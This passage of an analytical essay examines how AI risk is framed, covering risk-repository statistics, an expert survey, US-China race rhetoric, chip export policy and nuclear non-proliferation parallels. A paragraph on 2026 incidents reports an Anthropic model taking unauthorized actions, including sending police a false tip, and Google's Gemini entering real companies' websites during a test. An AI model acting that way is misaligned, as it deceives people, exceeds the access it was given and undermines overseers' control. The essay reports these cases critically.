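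The reply is that good advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. An honest AI could correctly tell a company director both that automation was making people powerless and that her company would fail if it alone stopped automating. Ownership and voting rights also depend on government enforcement, and a government that needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes would have less reason to provide it.

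The reply convinces me that obedient AI isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people will fail to coordinate. People have coordinated before on dangers that no country could deal with alone, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Within a country, laws and courts can change everyone's incentives at once. No authority can do that between countries, so governments would have to negotiate, preferably while they still depend on the people who want them to. The argument is also a forecast from general reasoning, and nobody has measured how fast the process would go or whether it has begun.

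### Counting risks and weighing them

Deliberate misuse makes up a smaller part of the published concern about AI than the framing of good and bad actors would suggest. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classified most of them by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to people. The rest arose from interactions between the two or had no clear source. They separately classified the risks by intent, with 35 per cent intentional, 35 per cent unintentional and the rest unspecified.

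Deliberate human acts can account for at most 35 per cent of the classified risks, because the intentional risks include some that AI systems cause. Even that figure probably overstates the role of bad actors, since Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. This definition could cover harm that a company knowingly accepts to make a profit.

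But these are percentages of entries on lists. A list with 99 kinds of online fraud and one engineered pandemic would be 99 per cent fraud, though the pandemic could easily do more harm than all the fraud combined. A danger that many authors write about can also appear many times. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture how likely or severe any risk is. The figures show that people have thought about many harms that need no bad actor, but not that those harms are bigger.

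A survey of experts comes closer to measuring the size of these harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They estimated the harm each risk would cause by 2030 if companies and governments added no new precautions, and the harm if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column applies the study's definitions of each risk.

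| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical precautions | Requires deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | No |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

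Of these risks, only weapons and cyberattacks requires someone to use AI deliberately to do damage, though bad actors could make the others worse. Dangerous capabilities, for instance, include skills such as designing weapons, which could cause mass harm through misuse as well as through misalignment or some other failure. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. So they took bad actors very seriously but didn't consider them most of the problem.

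The order of the five means little, since their average scores differ by only 0.05. The percentages are also averages of experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as measured frequencies. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, so an expert who was thinking mainly about money could give a high figure without expecting mass casualties. Each expert also had to imagine what the precautions would be. Still, the experts expected precautions to more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition, the most clearly structural risk of the five.

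### What the builder can still change

The same experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI were among those most responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They reasoned that developers make the design choices that everyone else depends on. Competition can push a careful developer to cut corners, but it doesn't make all developers alike. Competence at safety is also part of being a good actor.

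The incidents of 2026 show some of the choices open to developers. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Google's Gemini model had guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Bot Mutiny reports that Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google maintains that the model stopped each time. One difference in disclosure isn't enough to rank the two companies, and Philadelphia's police called Anthropic's own two-month delay "unacceptable". The two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, also limit what they will give up. By September, both had taken steps such as pausing some training or slowing some releases, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports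 that "neither is stopping".

Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to identify careful developers, because those who search hardest will have the most to report. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them, and a developer that never checked its transcripts would have had no such incident to report.

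## How the framing shapes government policy

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues counted competition between developers or states among the most serious risks from AI. Governments can intensify that competition by how they describe it. An official who believes her country is racing a bad actor will judge chip sales, safety laws and treaties differently from one who thinks two countries are developing a useful technology at the same time.

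Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a risk in itself, alongside an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. An article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) went further, arguing that believing in a race was more dangerous for countries than falling behind, because the belief would lead all of them to rush unsafe systems into use.

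### From naming a rival to provoking one

The framing starts to shape policy when a government names a rival. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. An American defence contractor and a think tank soon described a contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's ambition was real, but a government can want a leading AI industry without wanting to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. Talk of a race makes it easy to confuse the two aims.

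Officials who believe in a race tend to count the rival's gains as their own losses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download for free. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, so many people saw a benefit in it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took R1 as proof that the race was very competitive. He said President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies" without considering what China would do, and that Trump had been right to revoke it.

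Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and Sacks counted such requirements as lost time. Opponents of regulation had used the same argument in California in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, funded a website with a warning to residents that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The governor vetoed it, but he mainly objected that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, so the veto doesn't show that the warning about China worked.

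*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful argument against AI rules in both American parties, though Democrats more often reply that good rules can help American companies. An article in Lawfare objects that this fear displaces the cost-benefit analysis that officials apply to every other technology. If the United States is four months ahead, a two-week safety test uses up about an eighth of its lead. That delay is worthwhile if the test prevents a serious accident but wasted if it prevents nothing. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that eight or nine such tests would use up the whole lead. But someone who thinks any lost ground could be fatal never weighs the delay against the benefits.

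Finally, the rival may respond. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's most advanced chips. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that if China's leaders took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, they might act first to prevent it. Both are predictions. China announced its ambition to lead in AI five years before the main chip controls, so American restrictions can't have created it, but they could still push it towards superintelligence or military uses.

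There is a little experimental evidence of such a reaction among ordinary people. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that some Chinese internet users became more willing to share personal data with private companies after reading a reminder of the two countries' competition in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The effect was clearest among men and people with degrees, and the researchers thought nationalism probably explained it. Data is useful for building AI, so pressure on Chinese companies might lead people in China to help them by sharing more of it, although survey answers are only weak evidence that the industry would become stronger.

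### Companies with something to sell

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. One of the four authors gives many of the examples in *Transformer*. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovations such as face recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

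The pattern continued after the technology improved. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. When the administration asked for advice on AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on its training data.

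Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would like to buy advanced chips, and it wants to keep those chips from China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called such controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

People with nothing to sell also believed in the race. Several of Biden's technology advisers came from research organisations that worried about AGI, and Open Philanthropy had funded two of the groups that seem to have influenced the administration. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so the writer was criticising people connected to the publication's own funder.

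These examples are good evidence that companies invoked China when they wanted something, but weaker evidence that the companies changed what governments did. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and an administration friendly to business might have opposed AI rules anyway.

### What would count as winning

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. For the commission, winning meant acquiring AGI before China did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the recommendation as a sign of how far belief in a race had spread.

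The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and compared this with the space race. The plan proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up the building of data centres and buy more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. It also supported some precautions, such as research on controlling AI and having laboratories buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screen orders.

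Unlike the space race, which had a clear finish with astronauts on the Moon, an AI race has no clear finish. Not all of Trump's advisers thought AGI was close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks thought winning meant that the world "runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to winning a market than to reaching a fixed endpoint.

This difference strongly affected chip policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, officially to hold back its armed forces and mass surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had set the broader goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, senior officials became more concerned about AGI and came to see the controls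 as a way to stop China from developing it first.

Trump's officials kept the language of a race but reversed much of the policy. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the slogan on the Action Plan's cover, "Winning the Race", with the decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own.

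Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Washington as arguing for maximum speed at home and maximum denial of technology to China. That fits the Biden administration's chip policy much better than Trump's. Rendall and colleagues see the chip sales to China as evidence that the United States has not consistently raced at all, but officials may instead have been racing for market share. Calling it a race doesn't settle which policy is right, because selling a rival the chips it needs makes little sense if the aim is to reach AGI first but does make sense if the aim is to have everyone use American technology.

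### What China's leaders say they want

Public documents suggest that China's leaders mainly want AI to strengthen the economy. Their most comprehensive strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through different industries and cope with demographic problems, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore "development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

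This evidence has limits. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is far from the biggest Chinese spender. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they base this on what it says and does in public. A government with a secret project might publish the same plans. It is reasonable for American officials to prepare for that possibility, but not to treat it as fact when deciding whether to adopt a safety rule.

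Chinese state media also divide the world into good and bad actors. In *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion piece in the state-run Global Times, Su (2026) describes American policy as "containment". She dismisses as political the accusation that Chinese companies stole American technology through distillation, and praises China for sharing open models with more countries. A professor she quotes connects closed models with "monopolistic capital". The contrast is selective, because the open letter she was writing about came from American companies that also support open models.

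Talk of an AI race may also undercut people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but supporters of regulation in Washington face the same difficulty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a comparable reluctance to regulate in Beijing, though the evidence is more circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

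### Whether the word "race" changes minds

Researchers have rarely tested whether race language changes public support for regulation or cooperation. The most relevant experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. In 2018 researchers told a sample of Americans that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another warned of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third also warned of war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

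The articles mostly made little difference. Only the one quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 per cent. The article quoting Hawking contained a similar warning and had no such effect, so the result may be partly due to Musk's name or to chance.

Everyone in this experiment had read that a race was beginning, so it can't show what effect the word "race" has. A proper test would describe the same safety law or treaty to two groups and mention a race to only one. The Chinese experiment on personal data had a more suitable design, but its researchers asked about privacy. Neither study is adequate evidence that race language turns people against regulation or cooperation.

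Polls suggest that many people want both to lead and to be careful. In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72 per cent rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. In the GovAI experiment, too, people's views on military spending were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China.

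Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans thought being the AI leader was important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation. In the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. A US president who wanted stricter AI rules would therefore have public support for them, but less support for making them with other countries.

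### The nuclear precedent

Governments have previously sorted states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Its other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

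The treaty's drafters defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, rather than trying to decide which countries were responsible. This definition included China. American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, partly because they expected a nuclear-armed China to be reckless. China has since kept a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia and has never used a nuclear weapon, so the officials' judgement was at best doubtful.

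The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticised such judgements in a 1999 article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*. He examined four common arguments that nuclear weapons were safe in Western hands but dangerous in the Third World: that poor countries couldn't afford them, couldn't reliably deter one another, lacked the technical skill to keep them safe, and had leaders too immature to be trusted with them. Gusterson argued that people could say much the same about the established powers. The United States, for instance, had accidentally dropped hydrogen bombs on North Carolina and Spain when its aircraft broke up.

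Gusterson's criticism is a good reason to distrust the sorting of countries into good and bad actors, but not a reason for more countries to have the bomb. If every holder is fallible, each new one adds danger. Suppose each nuclear state has an independent 1 per cent chance per decade of starting a nuclear war. With today's nine nuclear states, the chance of at least one war is about 9 per cent per decade. With 25, the highest number that President Kennedy feared in 1963, it would be about 22 per cent. This argument for limiting nuclear weapons doesn't require anyone to be a good actor, and it applies equally to the countries that already have them. Those countries, however, have been much keener on stopping others than on disarming.

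The same reasoning would support a limit on the number of superintelligence projects, including American ones. Describing AI development as a race encourages people to see only the other side's project as dangerous.

The Manhattan Project is also a weak argument for racing. American and British scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The work continued, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that being first clearly mattered in the Second World War, because the war would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had got the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is worth racing for therefore depends partly on whether the rivalry with China is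 more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

In other ways AI is unlike nuclear weapons. It is harder to inspect, because most computers look alike from outside and a quarter of American businesses already use AI. By contrast, a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which few businesses need. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can run as many copies as their chips allow. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. Being careful also protects an owner less against a misaligned superintelligence than against a bomb, because a bomb has no aims of its own.

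In most countries that contributed to the nuclear order, governments also controlled the technology, while private companies lead in AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a group of experts conclude that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman's proposed treaty would avoid part of the problem by covering only attempts to build superintelligence.

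### A threat both countries share

The non-proliferation treaty is also an example of enemies working together. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it jointly during the Cold War, because each preferred a world with fewer nuclear powers. Although they still regarded each other as bad actors, they agreed that some others would be worse.

American and Chinese experts have proposed something similar for AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, participants from both countries discuss terrorists, criminals and other private groups as a threat to both governments. Kyle Chan, an American participant, makes three proposals:

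- The two countries could agree on common safeguards against help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise attackers can simply choose whichever country's models are least restricted.
- They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what those people asked for.
- They could set up a hotline. A group might attack one country while making the attack appear to come from the other, and officials would need a quick way to find out who was responsible.

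Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, thinks this is feasible if the two sides work on specific dangers, take small steps and avoid holding back poorer countries' development. Michael O'Hanlon, another American, is less hopeful. He supports Chan's ideas but expects them to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against each other. He also suggests that China and Taiwan find a settlement they can both accept.

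The hotline and the common safeguards seem the easiest parts to negotiate, since neither requires the governments to agree on who the bad actors are. Sharing information about users does require this, and governments that both consider terrorists bad actors can still disagree about who is a terrorist. China's government has treated some peaceful dissidents as security threats, so an American company that told it what they had asked an AI could put them in prison. Some hackers also work for governments while appearing to be independent.

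Researchers in the United States and China have so far made more progress than their governments in working together on AI governance. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting in March 2026 at which researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. The two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Later that year the Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. But Bessent had written that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. By October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump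 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Some people who want their side to lead also want AI to develop more slowly. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments can't agree to slow down without a way to do it and to check that others are doing the same, so building the tools first is sensible even for people who don't want to use them yet.

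Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him, although the four had distrusted one another for much of the previous decade. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described the laws he wanted. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing and evaluators. The government could block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

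The proposed wait shows why Amodei combines caution with competition. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier. If Chinese developers kept working during a wait of 60 to 90 days, American companies could lose half to three-quarters of that lead. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by denying China chips. This would make the wait safer for the United States, but the reaction to his September plan suggested that it would also make Beijing harder to persuade.

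Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to benefit themselves. His objection has some force, as did Techdirt's similar complaint about the cost of compulsory tests. But it is weaker against the proposed wait, which would mainly hold back companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Exempting weaker models, an idea Amodei has welcomed, would address part of the objection, and letting someone other than the leading companies write the tests would address more of it.

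President Trump objected that slowing down AI would endanger American dominance. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he and his allies dismissed the AI leaders' fears as exaggerated or self-serving. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a New York Times headline from the same week, according to which he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. If that were true, AI policy would only need to be concerned with who was president.

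### What each view recommends

Karnofsky's two frames, competition and caution, lead to different advice on all these issues. A third, structural view, which tries to change the pressures on everyone at once, leads to different advice again. Few people hold just one of these views. Amodei, for example, bases his chip policy mainly on competition and his proposed wait on caution. The table gives the advice that follows most naturally from each view.

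| Issue | Competition | Caution | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Withhold them from China if the aim is to reach AGI first, or sell them if the aim is to keep China dependent on American technology | Use control over chips to limit the largest training projects in every country, including the United States | Offer access to chips in return for inspection, and consider whether a ban would make China race harder |
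| Model release | Keep the best models from rivals, and promote American models everywhere else | Test models before release, and delay any that could do serious harm | Apply the same tests to every developer, so that one careless release doesn't lower the standard for the rest |
| Safety rules | Accept rules that prevent theft or build customers' trust, and resist those that cost time | Adopt binding rules even if they use up some of the lead | Make rules take effect for all competitors together, so that careful companies don't lose by following them |
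| Talks with China | Negotiate from a position of strength, mainly about shared threats such as terrorism | Seek limits on dangerous development, starting before either side has superintelligence | Build hotlines, inspections and other ways for each side to check that the other is holding back |
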